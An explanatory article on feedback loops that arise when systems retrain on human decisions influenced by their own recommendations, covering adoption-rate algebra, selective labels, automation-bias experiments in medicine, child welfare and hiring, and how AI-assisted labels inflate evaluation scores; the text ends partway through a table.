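# Feedback loops when a system learns from human decisions shaped by its own recommendations

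## How does a system come to learn from its own recommendations?

A feedback loop in machine learning arises when a model's output affects the data that developers later use to train it. To train a model, developers collect cases with an answer attached to each and adjust the model until it reproduces the answers. Very often the answers come from people at work, such as doctors who diagnose patients, moderators who decide whether to take down a post, and recruiters who decide whether to invite a candidate. Once the model is in use, these people see its suggestion before they decide. The organisation still collects their decisions as human answers, although the decisions now partly reflect the model's suggestions.

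*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes the cycle on online platforms. A platform trains its recommender on users' choices, the recommender influences their next choices, and those choices go into the next round of training. Much the same happens when an official or clinician uses a system's recommendations to make decisions about other people, except that the official or clinician is usually expected to catch the system's mistakes.

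### A benefits office

Take an invented benefits office. It pays housing support and can investigate only some of the claims it receives. For years its caseworkers read the claims and decided, with no software to advise them, which ones to flag for investigation. The office kept those decisions and trained a model on them. Since then the work has gone like this:

1. A claim arrives, and the system recommends flagging it or letting it through.
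2. A caseworker sees the claim together with the recommendation and records a decision.
3. The office acts on the decision. Flagged claims go to an investigator and the others go to payment.
4. The office stores the claim, with the caseworker's decision as the right answer.
5. After some months the office trains a new version on the stored claims and puts it in the place of the old one.

One pass through these steps is a retraining round.

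The caseworker's click in step 2 both decides whether a claim is flagged and supplies training data. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the usual phrase for such an arrangement, *human in the loop*, to several origins. In aviation and in debates on autonomous weapons, it meant a person who prevents harm and authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, it meant a person whose interactions supply material for further training. The benefits office gives the caseworker both roles. If the system wrongly recommends flagging a claim and the caseworker goes along, the claimant is investigated without cause, and the next version is trained on the case as an example of a claim that a human thought worth investigating.

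The *operator* is the person who sees the recommendation and makes the recorded decision. Here that is the caseworker; in other settings it is a doctor, an annotator or a user. The recorded decision is the *label*, which a later version of the system learns to reproduce. The *ground truth* is the correct answer for the case, whatever anyone recorded. In this office, it is whether the claim really contains an error or a fraud that justifies an investigation. Labels sometimes differed from the ground truth even before the office had any software, because caseworkers make mistakes.

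The office trains on the labels all the same, since it has nothing else. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, give this situation a formal statement. In each period a firm chooses the model that minimises

L(new model's answers, last period's human answers),

where L measures how far apart the two sets of answers are. The firm would prefer to minimise L(new model's answers, ground truth), but finding the ground truth can cost too much. A correct diagnosis, in their example, may take the knowledge of several specialists. So the firm treats the human answer as the ground truth. The trouble is that a model can bring the first quantity down to zero by reproducing every mistake in the labels, and a firm that watches only this quantity cannot tell whether its labels are getting better or worse from one round to the next.

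### Why agreement is not adoption

A manager who wants to know how much caseworkers rely on the system can readily check the *agreement rate*, the share of cases in which the recorded decision matches the recommendation, for whatever reason. Recorded decisions that differ from the recommendation are *overrides*.

The manager can't answer the question from the agreement rate, because careless and careful caseworkers could produce identical logs. Caseworkers might accept the day's recommendations without opening a file, in which case the logs contain only the old model's output under the caseworkers' names. They might instead read every file and form their own views, which match the recommendations because the system is good enough. Each decision then independently confirms a recommendation.

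What the logs lack is the *unaided judgement*, the decision that the operator would have made without seeing the recommendation. The *adoption rate*, written a, is defined in terms of it: the share of cases in which the operator records the recommendation whatever their unaided judgement would have been. Write h for the share of operators who would answer "yes, flag it" unaided. When the system recommends flagging a claim, then

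agreement rate = a + (1 − a) × h.

The first term is copying. The second covers operators who judged for themselves and came to the same answer. Turned round, the equation gives

a = (agreement rate − h) / (1 − h),

and the office cannot use it, because it has the agreement rate and has no figure for h. Its caseworkers stopped deciding unaided on the day the system arrived. There is a worse case too. If every caseworker would have flagged the claim anyway, h is 1, the fraction becomes zero over zero, and no quantity of such cases will reveal whether anyone copied.

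Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reach the same limit in a different way in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define reliance as the probability that a decision-maker follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human's own judgment, and leave it undefined when the two match. This probability equals a only if operators are as likely to copy the recommendation when they would have disagreed with it as when they would have agreed. That may well be false of real caseworkers, who might copy the recommendation on obvious claims and examine the unusual ones themselves.

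Experimenters get round the problem by asking people for their judgement both before and after they see the advice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people judged whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue, then saw a screening tool's advice and judged again. Researchers can use the two answers to calculate the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the number of decisions the user switched to agree with the system, divided by the number on which the two initially disagreed. Other studies use the "weight of advice", which measures on a continuous scale how far people move towards the advice (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025). The benefits office can't calculate either measure because it stores only the decision made after seeing the advice.

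The same algebra shows how an operator's power to correct the system shrinks. When the system recommends flagging, the share of overrides is (1 − a) × (1 − h), because an override requires a caseworker to judge the claim independently and disagree. If adoption rises, overrides fall in proportion to 1 − a, even though the caseworkers' unaided opinions of the claims have not changed. The next version then trains on fewer corrections, and a reader of the logs could easily mistake the drop in overrides for an improvement in the model.

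### Three routes into the training data

**Copying** occurs when, for example, the system recommends flagging a sound claim and the caseworker records that recommendation, so the label repeats the old model's error. Sühr and colleagues stress that the recommendation changes the quality of the label but not the ground truth, just as a patient has the same disease whatever the doctor writes down. Copying is the main subject here because on this route a person records every label before it reaches the training data and could, at least in principle, stop the error.

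**Selection.** Suppose the caseworkers run short of time and open only the claims that the system recommends flagging. The rest are paid without anyone deciding on them, so they get no label. The same gap appears if the office trains on investigators' findings instead of caseworkers' decisions, since findings exist only for claims that somebody investigated. Statisticians call this problem *selective labels*. Bail is the standard example, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes earlier bail decisions as censoring the outcomes that risk tools are supposed to predict. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes the same difficulty at a child-maltreatment hotline, where the outcome becomes visible only if a person screens the case in.

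On this route, the model can go badly wrong even if every label is accurate. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a tiny constructed population. In terms of loans, every applicant would repay, but nine in ten have a trait that counts against them in the model. The lender rejects these applicants and never learns that they would have repaid. It approves the remaining tenth, who all repay. Retraining on them alone pushes the weight on the trait to the highest value the lender allows, whereas labels for everyone would have brought it down to zero. The error comes entirely from the missing cases, since nobody changes their behaviour in response to the model.

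**Changed outcomes.** Acting on a prediction can change the outcome, so the label the system learns from may be accurate even though the prediction influenced it. Suppose a caseworker flags a claim for housing support and the office suspends payment during the investigation. The claimant falls behind with the rent and loses the flat. When the investigator opens the file, there is no tenancy, so the claim is now invalid and the office records a correct prediction. Alternatively, a letter announcing the investigation could prompt a claimant to correct an honest mistake on the form, so the investigator finds nothing. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) calls the first kind of prediction self-fulfilling and the second self-negating. In its hospital examples, a forecast of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and a forecast of readmission can prompt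 the follow-up care that prevents it.

One office can have all three routes. Valdrighi and colleagues study models that change a population and also determine whose outcomes become visible. If a caseworker in an office using such a model also copied its recommendations, that would add the third route.

### The routes in Pagan's classification

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) gives the most systematic account of these loops. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues based their classification on dynamical systems theory and checked it against 24 papers, mostly on algorithmic fairness. They treat a decision system as a chain of blocks. A person enters, the system measures some features, a model makes a prediction, a decision follows, and an outcome later appears. A feedback loop exists when the decision affects an earlier block, and the type of loop depends on which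 block it affects.

| Loop | What the decision changes | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system | People in a heavily investigated district stop applying |
| Individual | The person's real circumstances | A suspended payment puts a claimant into debt |
| Feature | The characteristics that the model takes as input | A past investigation stays on file and raises the next score |
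| ML model | The data for training or testing the model | Only flagged claims produce a finding |
| Outcome | The outcome, before anyone observes it | The tenancy ends during the investigation |

Selection corresponds to the ML model loop, and changed outcomes correspond to the outcome loop. Pagan and colleagues point out that the outcome loop closes only if the outcome goes back into the model in some form, for instance as training data.

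Copying is harder to classify. It fits Pagan and colleagues' definition of the ML model loop, in which the decision modifies the training or validation data. It fits Fybish and Susnjak's restatement more clearly, in which the training data depends on decisions based on the model's earlier predictions. But in the original classification's examples, the decision determines which cases enter the data. An employer learns only about the candidates it hired, a lender only about the loans it granted, and the police only about the streets they patrolled. Pagan and colleagues add that there is no ML model loop where a case enters the data regardless of the decision, which would exclude copying, because every claim enters the data whether or not it was flagged.

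The mismatch arises because the benefits office records its decision where the outcome should be. The classification treats the two as separate quantities, and the model learns from the outcome. Pagan and colleagues allow for human deciders who weigh information from outside the model, and they say that others can extend their scheme, so it seems fair to count copying as an ML model loop in the broad sense. But they link that loop to representation bias, in which the sample stops resembling the population. Copying leaves the sample intact and makes the answers worse, which is measurement bias, and they associate that with the feature and outcome loops. An auditor who compared the claims in the training data with the claims the office receives would therefore find no problem.

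### Data that no person has touched

A better-known concern is models training on text, images or labels produced by other models. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, list it alongside loops that run through human behaviour, and note that large amounts of such synthetic data can in some circumstances degrade the resulting models. In the extreme case, usually called "model collapse", errors compound as each generation of models trains on data generated by earlier ones. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports a related effect in medical test sets, where treating machine-made labels as settled truth can bias the models that train against them.

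In that setting there is no operator, so there is no unaided judgement and nobody to override anything. The benefits office has caseworkers, who in a share 1 − a of cases add something the old model did not supply. Whether that improves the labels depends on how good their judgement is. As a approaches 1, the labels become what a machine would have produced alone, but the database still names a caseworker as the author of each. A developer who took care to exclude synthetic data would therefore still include them. Kolt and colleagues mention a borderline case in which annotators pass their labelling work to an AI model.

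### Two meanings of "performative"

The literature on these loops calls a prediction "performative" if making it helps to change what it predicts. Juan Perdomo and colleagues coined the term "performative prediction" in 2020, borrowing an idea with a longer history in linguistics and economics. The clearest case is a prediction that changes the outcome, though Pagan and colleagues say the term can cover any of their five loops. Sühr and colleagues extend it to cases where people copy the recommendation, which changes the label but not the truth.

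People also call human control over a system "performative" in the ordinary sense of being done for show. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes "fictional human oversight", arrangements that keep up the appearance of control while weakening actual control. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) similarly denies that a person who does little more than rubber-stamp automated outputs provides meaningful oversight. *Nominal authority* is a better name for authority that exists in the procedure but changes few or no decisions, and using it reserves "performative" for predictions.

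Nominal authority and feedback loops often occur together, since a caseworker who copies every recommendation has only nominal authority and also lets each recommendation shape the label the office will later use to score the model. But either can occur without the other. A caseworker may weigh a claim carefully, decide to suspend payment, and so cause the invalid claim that the system predicted. An office that never retrains its model can have caseworkers with nominal authority and no feedback loop.

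## How often do people follow a recommendation they are meant to judge?

Experimenters can estimate the adoption rate that the benefits office can't, because they plant wrong recommendations among right ones and know which are which. Let u be the share of cases that people would get right unaided. If they copy the recommendation in a share a of cases and judge the rest for themselves, then

accuracy when the recommendation is right = a + (1 − a) × u,

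accuracy when the recommendation is wrong = (1 − a) × u,

and subtracting the second from the first leaves a. This assumes that the two sets of cases are equally hard and that people copy good and bad advice equally often. If they copy good advice more often, the difference falls between the two rates. In the main studies of the question, estimates of this kind run from about a fifth to about four fifths.

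### Anchoring

People who see a suggested answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, recounts a study in which estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience anchored on a property's listing price as heavily as undergraduates did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement. A manager therefore probably can't find out how far caseworkers rely on a system by asking them.

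The suggestion can also come from a person. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version of the exercise and 2 in the other. The researchers told about half the teachers that a colleague had proposed the 5, and the rest that an AI system had.

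A teacher who copied the 5 would end up three points from the fair mark. When the 5 was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought an AI had proposed it. They finished 1.58 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.38 if they thought a colleague had proposed it. About 53% of the error therefore remained with the AI label and 46% with the colleague label. With statistical controls, the AI label increased the remaining error by 22%. When the 5 was too generous, teachers finished 1.81 points away with the AI label and 1.93 with the colleague label, a difference that could easily be chance.

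Since so much of the error remained when the proposed mark was attributed to a colleague, the mark itself may matter more than the AI label. The experiment can't confirm this, because every teacher saw a proposed mark and some of the apparent error may be ordinary disagreement about grading. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect to the AI's perceived competence. The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect, because teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both versions and gave those ratings after grading.

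### Acting on wrong advice and missing what the system missed

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when available information shows it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides it into two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, as when a caseworker flags a sound claim because the system recommended it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not point it out.

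*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions. In the study, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The accuracy figures in the table come from *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The table's last column is the difference between the two accuracies, as in the equations above.

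| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Estimated adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 60% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 37% |

These rates are high for trained readers, but Dratsch and colleagues simulated the AI and made nearly a third of its later suggestions wrong. The figures show how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, and a hospital could not use them to estimate its own error rate.

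*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which experience helped more. Nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI markings. When the AI marked harmless vessels as aneurysms, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

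When AI suggestions missed a cancer, mammography readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade report on an eye-tracking experiment. Readers also fixed their gaze less often and for less time, which left them less basis for disagreeing with the AI.

People who change their answer after seeing a recommendation have not always simply copied it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they revised a grade after seeing AI output. Their reasons divided fairly evenly between noticing a finding they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than their own first view, and other or unclear causes. Residents in the first group had looked again and used their own judgement,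 as a hospital would want.

### Biased advice in hiring

Advice can also be wrong in a consistent direction, and a later model could learn that pattern. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose candidates for 16 jobs with help from simulated language models. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, and some of the models favoured particular races. Participants who had no AI or a neutral one chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025). HR Dive reports that those with a moderately biased AI adopted its preference, whichever group it favoured, and that those with a severely biased AI were only slightly less biased than its recommendations.

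*BiasLab* (2026), a later paper on measuring bias in language models, reports that participants picked the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. This experiment included a group without advice, so h can be estimated here, unlike in the benefits office. If equal rates mean an even chance of picking the favoured group unaided, then h = 0.5 and a = (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 80%. This is an upper bound because the 90% figure comes from the condition with the strongest effect.

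Wilson and colleagues found that an AI's bias could sway even people who thought its recommendations were poor or unimportant.

### A diagnostic system that gradually fails

People in all these experiments had used the system only briefly. A more worrying case for an organisation that retrains is a system that works well and then deteriorates, since its operators are supposed to notice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 people they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from a supposedly 96% accurate AI. The AI was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the researchers also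 paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had broken.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where the AI was always wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, 42% of their answers in the last block matched the AI's. They would have made some of those mistakes without the AI. If they adopted its advice at the same rate throughout, the drop in accuracy implies a rate of about 26% (23 points divided by 0.9, because the AI was already wrong in one of the first ten cases). The physicians therefore resisted most of the bad advice, but they still did worse with it than they would have done alone.

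Half the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise. Designers call this *cognitive forcing* and often recommend it because they expect someone who already has a view to use the advice to check it. Schlicker and colleagues also expected it to help. In the last block, however, 48% of this group's final answers matched the AI's wrong answers, compared with 35% in the group that saw the AI's answer first. Each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely, so the result is not enough to conclude that forming a view first does harm, but there was no sign that it helped.

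The confidence ratings suggest why. In the group that judged first, physicians became less confident in their initial answers as the AI got worse, although those answers did not become less accurate. These physicians apparently took the growing disagreement as evidence that they were wrong. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked about changes.

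### People who disregard the advice

Psychologists have also found the opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, in which people stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is more accurate than they are. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the two literatures mostly study different tasks. Work on automation bias usually concerns diagnosis, where there is an answer to find, while work on aversion usually concerns forecasts of human behaviour, such as how a student will perform, where everyone is sometimes wrong. Checking a housing claim for errors is closer to diagnosis. Aversion also depends on seeing the mistakes, and a caseworker rarely learns what happened to claims that went straight to payment.

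The best evidence of people overruling a faulty system comes from real decisions at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county gave the hotline workers, who decided which calls to investigate, a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. The tool labelled the riskiest calls as mandatory investigations, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave one of these uninvestigated. The county later discovered that a glitch had been feeding wrong inputs to the model, so the tool had shown wrong scores for some calls. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with the ones the model should have produced.

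The workers investigated 66% of all calls that displayed the mandatory label, and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. They investigated about 45% of calls overall. If they would have investigated the wrongly labelled calls at that rate unaided, adoption was (0.57 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45), or about 22%. The true figure may well be lower, because displayed scores were usually close to the correct ones, so many of these families probably had fairly high scores anyway.

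The workers were even better at catching risks that the tool had understated. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. The follow-up visits supported these decisions. Social workers opened a case after more than half of their visits in the first group and 15% in the second. The workers also took the tool into account. After it was introduced, they investigated 71% of calls whose correct score was among the highest, up from 58%.

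In two experiments by economists, people gave AI predictions too little weight on average. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), professional radiologists did so and gained nothing from the predictions on average. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people checking facts online did so largely because they overrated their own information, but they also put in less effort when the AI was confident.

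These results and the mammography experiment can both hold, because the economists compare how much weight people give the advice with how much it deserves. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time and a doctor would do best to follow it in nearly every case. A doctor who copies it in half of all cases is underusing it but still repeats about half of its mistakes. The copied mistakes matter more for the feedback loop than the underuse does.

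### What raises and lowers adoption

Heavy workloads are widely suspected of causing overreliance. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks may increase it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which anchoring grew stronger when people had less time. Participants in the heart-sounds trial were not under time pressure and could replay each recording as often as they liked, so people working in a busy clinic might well do worse.

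**The effort of refusing** is easier for an office to change. Many interfaces let an operator accept a recommendation with one click but require a written reason for refusing it. Beck and colleagues tested a smaller difference in effort. They showed 2,784 online workers tables from company reports and asked whether an AI had extracted the right figure for greenhouse gas emissions. Half of the workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to supply the right one.

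The extra step reduced corrections. Workers let more wrong figures through but also changed fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for workers without the extra step. That advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for workers' characteristics. The paper's abstract stresses the missed errors, which makes the step sound more harmful than these results warrant. The drop in corrections still matters for an office that learns from overrides, because it took only a small amount of extra work to cause it. A required written justification could have a larger effect, a possibility that Beck and colleagues raise for loan officers but did not test.

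Fear of blame could work in a similar way. A caseworker who follows a wrong recommendation can point to the system, but one who wrongly overrides it bears the blame alone. None of these studies varied how much blame people faced, so this explanation is plausible but untested. The closest evidence is the supervisor's approval in Allegheny County, where workers still declined to investigate 43% of the wrongly labelled calls. Accountability may even make people follow recommendations less often. In the Radiological Society of North America's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch said that automation bias can decrease if users feel accountable for their own decisions. The effect probably depends largely on whether the office holds people to account for wrong decisions or for departing from the system's recommendations.

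**Attitudes and incentives.** Beck and colleagues surveyed some of their workers a week before the task, and those who viewed AI more favourably let more of its errors through. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers made no difference. Neither did the quality of the first three suggestions, which the researchers had expected to affect how much workers trusted the rest. Wilson and colleagues found that a brief exercise helped somewhat. Participants who first took an implicit association test, which measures how readily people link social groups with particular ideas, became up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit common stereotypes about race and status.

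The evidence that explanations help people judge a model's advice is weaker than their popularity suggests. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which clinicians were right 61.7% of the time with advice from a systematically biased model and 63.9% of the time when the model also gave explanations. The difference was not statistically significant.

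The kind of error made a much larger difference in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Workers accepted 18% of figures that contained a misspelt or invented number, about 23% of those taken from the wrong year or category, and 69% of those that broke the task's definition rules. Since nobody did the task without suggestions, some of that 69% may reflect how hard the rules were. Whatever the cause, violations of the definition rules would be the most common errors in any training data built from the workers' answers.

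De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly attribute the overrides in Allegheny County to **independent information**. The workers had information from the call, and they could look up a family's history in the county's records even when the tool had read it as zero. By contrast, the doctors in the heart-sounds trial had little besides the recording and the AI's assessment of it. The hotline workers had also learned to make these decisions before they had a score to consult. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired after the tool was introduced would overrule it too.

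## What does a human label tell the system once the person has seen its suggestion?

Developers use human labels to train the next model and to evaluate the current one. The labels are less reliable for both purposes if the people who gave them had already seen the model's suggestion. A person gives an *assisted label* after seeing the suggestion and an *unassisted label* without seeing it. Measuring how far the two differ requires collecting both for the same cases.

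### One set of suggestions and two answer keys

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) made the comparison in a preregistered experiment with 410 online workers and more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 quotations from group conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Five workers read each quotation and ticked the labels that applied from a list of 20 things a speaker might mention, such as the influence of family and friends. A label counted as the crowd's decision if at least three of the five ticked it.

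A control group labeled quotations without suggestions. Three groups saw labels that a late-2023 version of GPT-4 had proposed for the same quotations. The first saw them as a line of text under the quotation, the second saw the same line with a note that it came from AI, and the third saw the suggested labels already highlighted in the interface. A fifth group saw a line of suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1.

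Without suggestions, the crowd applied 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. With suggestions, it applied 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the suggestions were presented. If h is 0.40, the formula gives an adoption rate of 68% to 78%. This estimate is for the majority decision of five people, and the rate for a single worker could differ.

The workers showed no clear sign of having stopped paying attention. They failed the built-in comprehension questions about as often with suggestions as without, and they took at least as long, though an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may account for some of that time. They also reported more confidence in their answers with suggestions.

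Schroeder and colleagues then used each set of crowd labels as an answer key and scored GPT-4 against it. Their score was F1, which combines precision, the share of the model's labels that are also in the key, with recall, the share of the key's labels that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a model applies a label to 20 quotations and an unaided crowd applies it to 10, with 8 in common. Measured against the crowd's labels, the model's precision is 0.4, its recall is 0.8, and its F1 is 0.53. If the crowd instead sees the model's suggestions and applies the label to 18 quotations, 16 of them in common with the model, F1 rises to 0.84 even though the model's output hasn't changed.

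Similarly, in the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 over the 20 labels was .47 against the key from unassisted workers and .79 against the key from workers who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama 3.1's average rose from .44 to .79 when its own suggestions shaped the key. GPT-4's score rose from .28 to .82 on the label for trust in community organisations, but stayed at .81 on the label for remarks about life after the pandemic, presumably because the unassisted workers already largely agreed with it there. A developer who had only the assisted key would have reported a far better model than one who had only the unassisted key, even though the model's output was the same.

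The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the New Yorkers. The unaided crowd found 4 quotations in which people based their vaccination decision on data, while the crowd that saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19.

Schroeder and colleagues caution that online workers may be unusually easy to influence, and that specialists or people with ties to the community might resist the suggestions more often. They also deliberately chose an ambiguous task. A newer model would probably start out matching the unaided crowd more often, so its score would have less room to rise.

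A harder problem with the word "inflated" is that the experiment had no ground truth apart from the workers' decisions, and untrained workers agreed with one another only weakly or moderately on these labels. Some of the suggestions they accepted may have been good labels that unaided workers had missed. The rise in F1 shows that the labels moved closer to the model's, but someone who thinks GPT-4 labels the quotations better than online workers do could call that an improvement.

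### Trained annotators and a blind comparison

An older linguistics experiment, *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), comes closer to settling whether assisted labels are worse. It used 360 sentences by learners of English and five students who had trained for two months and then spent five months annotating grammar. Each sentence was analysed by two parsers, programs that work out how the words of a sentence depend on one another, and by one student working from scratch. Three other students then each corrected one of the three analyses without knowing whether it came from a person or a program. This produced three answer keys for the same sentences. The table gives the share of words for which each parser found both the right governing word and the right grammatical relation, according to each key.

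| Answer key made by correcting | Turbo parser's score | RBG parser's score |
|---|---|---|
| A person's analysis | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers score equally well on the human-based key. On the key that began as its own output, each scores several points higher than the other, so an organisation that compared its existing system with a competitor's, using labels made with the existing system's help, would tend to keep the one it had. Each parser also scores higher on the key that began as the other's output than on the human-based key. The parsers were trained on the same data and sometimes gave the same answer where a person gave a different one, and both scores rose when a reviewer left that answer unchanged.

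The fifth student then ranked the competing answers wherever the keys differed, again without knowing their sources. This student preferred the human-based answer to the Turbo-based one in 62% to 64% of disagreements, depending on the type of annotation. The student preferred it in 74% to 85% of cases where a reviewer had approved something that only one parser had proposed, but in only 52% to 58% of cases where both parsers had proposed it.

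Assisted labels can be worse even when trained people give them, and most of the harm came from choices peculiar to a single parser. The judges split almost evenly on the choices that parsers shared, which suggests that part of the apparent inflation was legitimate, since the parsers may have been as right as the person on those words. However, the judges came from the same small group as the annotators and had learnt the same habits.

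### Agreement among annotators

Organisations often check labels by asking several people to label the same case and counting how often they agree. Suggestions also raise this rate of agreement. In the New York experiment, the five workers unanimously applied 8% of GPT-4's proposed labels when they worked unaided and 38% when the interface had highlighted them. People who lean towards the same suggestion give similar labels, even if they would have disagreed without it.

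Beck and colleagues point out that studies reporting good labels from this kind of work have often measured quality by agreement. They also note that the errors that survive tend to be systematic, whereas people working alone make more random ones. When several people vote, random errors partly cancel out, but systematic errors remain and give a later model a pattern to learn. Even without any AI, agreement is weak evidence of correctness. In *Modernizing Ground Truth*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) give the example of annotators who all take "student engagement" to mean raising a hand, and who would therefore agree almost perfectly while missing every pupil who was quietly absorbed.

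*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) concludes, by contrast, that suggestions did not distort judgement. Its annotators classified events in ambiguous videos, and those who started from a model's labels matched a consensus baseline about as well as those who did not. But the baseline pooled the answers of all six annotators of each video, apparently including those who had worked from suggestions. If the suggestions biased these annotators, they also shifted the baseline in the same direction, and the comparison could easily miss the bias.

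### What one approval is worth

A small model with invented numbers can illustrate how much information an assisted label carries. The system recommends yes or no and is right in 80% of cases. Operators would be right in 85% of cases unaided, and they are no more likely to err where the system errs than elsewhere. The adoption rate is 0.9, which is above the experiments' estimates of roughly 0.2 to 0.8 but might suit an office where people are used to the system and short of time.

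An operator who judges independently matches the recommendation when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 71% of cases. Therefore

agreement rate = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.71 = 97.1%,

labels that are correct = 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 80.5%.

If the office scores the model against these labels, the model's measured accuracy is its rate of agreement with the operators. That rate is 97.1%, although the model is right only 80% of the time. The labels are barely better than the model's raw output and worse than those the operators would have produced alone. Labels produced without the model's help would understate its accuracy, at 71%, because the operators' own mistakes would count against it. This is also a reason to be careful with the .47 in the New York experiment.

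To find out what a single approval tells the office, apply Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form multiplies odds:

odds after the approval = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an approval if the recommendation is right, divided by its probability if the recommendation is wrong. The operator approves a right recommendation with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.985 and a wrong one with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.915, so the ratio is about 1.08.

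Before anyone looks at the case, the odds that the recommendation is right are 80 to 20, or 4. The operator's approval raises them to about 4.3, a probability of about 81%. If the same operator had reached the same answer without seeing the recommendation, the odds would have been multiplied by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and the probability would have risen to about 96%. An office that records an approved recommendation as independently confirmed therefore puts the probability that it is right at 96% instead of 81%. Ordinary training on the label overstates its reliability even more, because the model learns to reproduce the label as though it were certainly right.

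Overrides are different, because only an operator who has judged the case can make one. An override has probability 0.1 × 0.15 if the recommendation is right and 0.1 × 0.85 if it is wrong. The factor of 0.1 cancels, leaving a ratio of 0.15/0.85, the same as for an unaided disagreement. After an override, the probability that the recommendation was right drops from 80% to 41%. The adoption rate doesn't affect that figure, but it does determine how common overrides are, and here they make up only 2.9% of cases.

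The result depends heavily on how often people copy:

| Adoption rate | Agreement rate, or the model's measured accuracy | Labels correct | Chance that an approved recommendation is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.0% | 85.0% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 76.8% | 84.0% | 92% |
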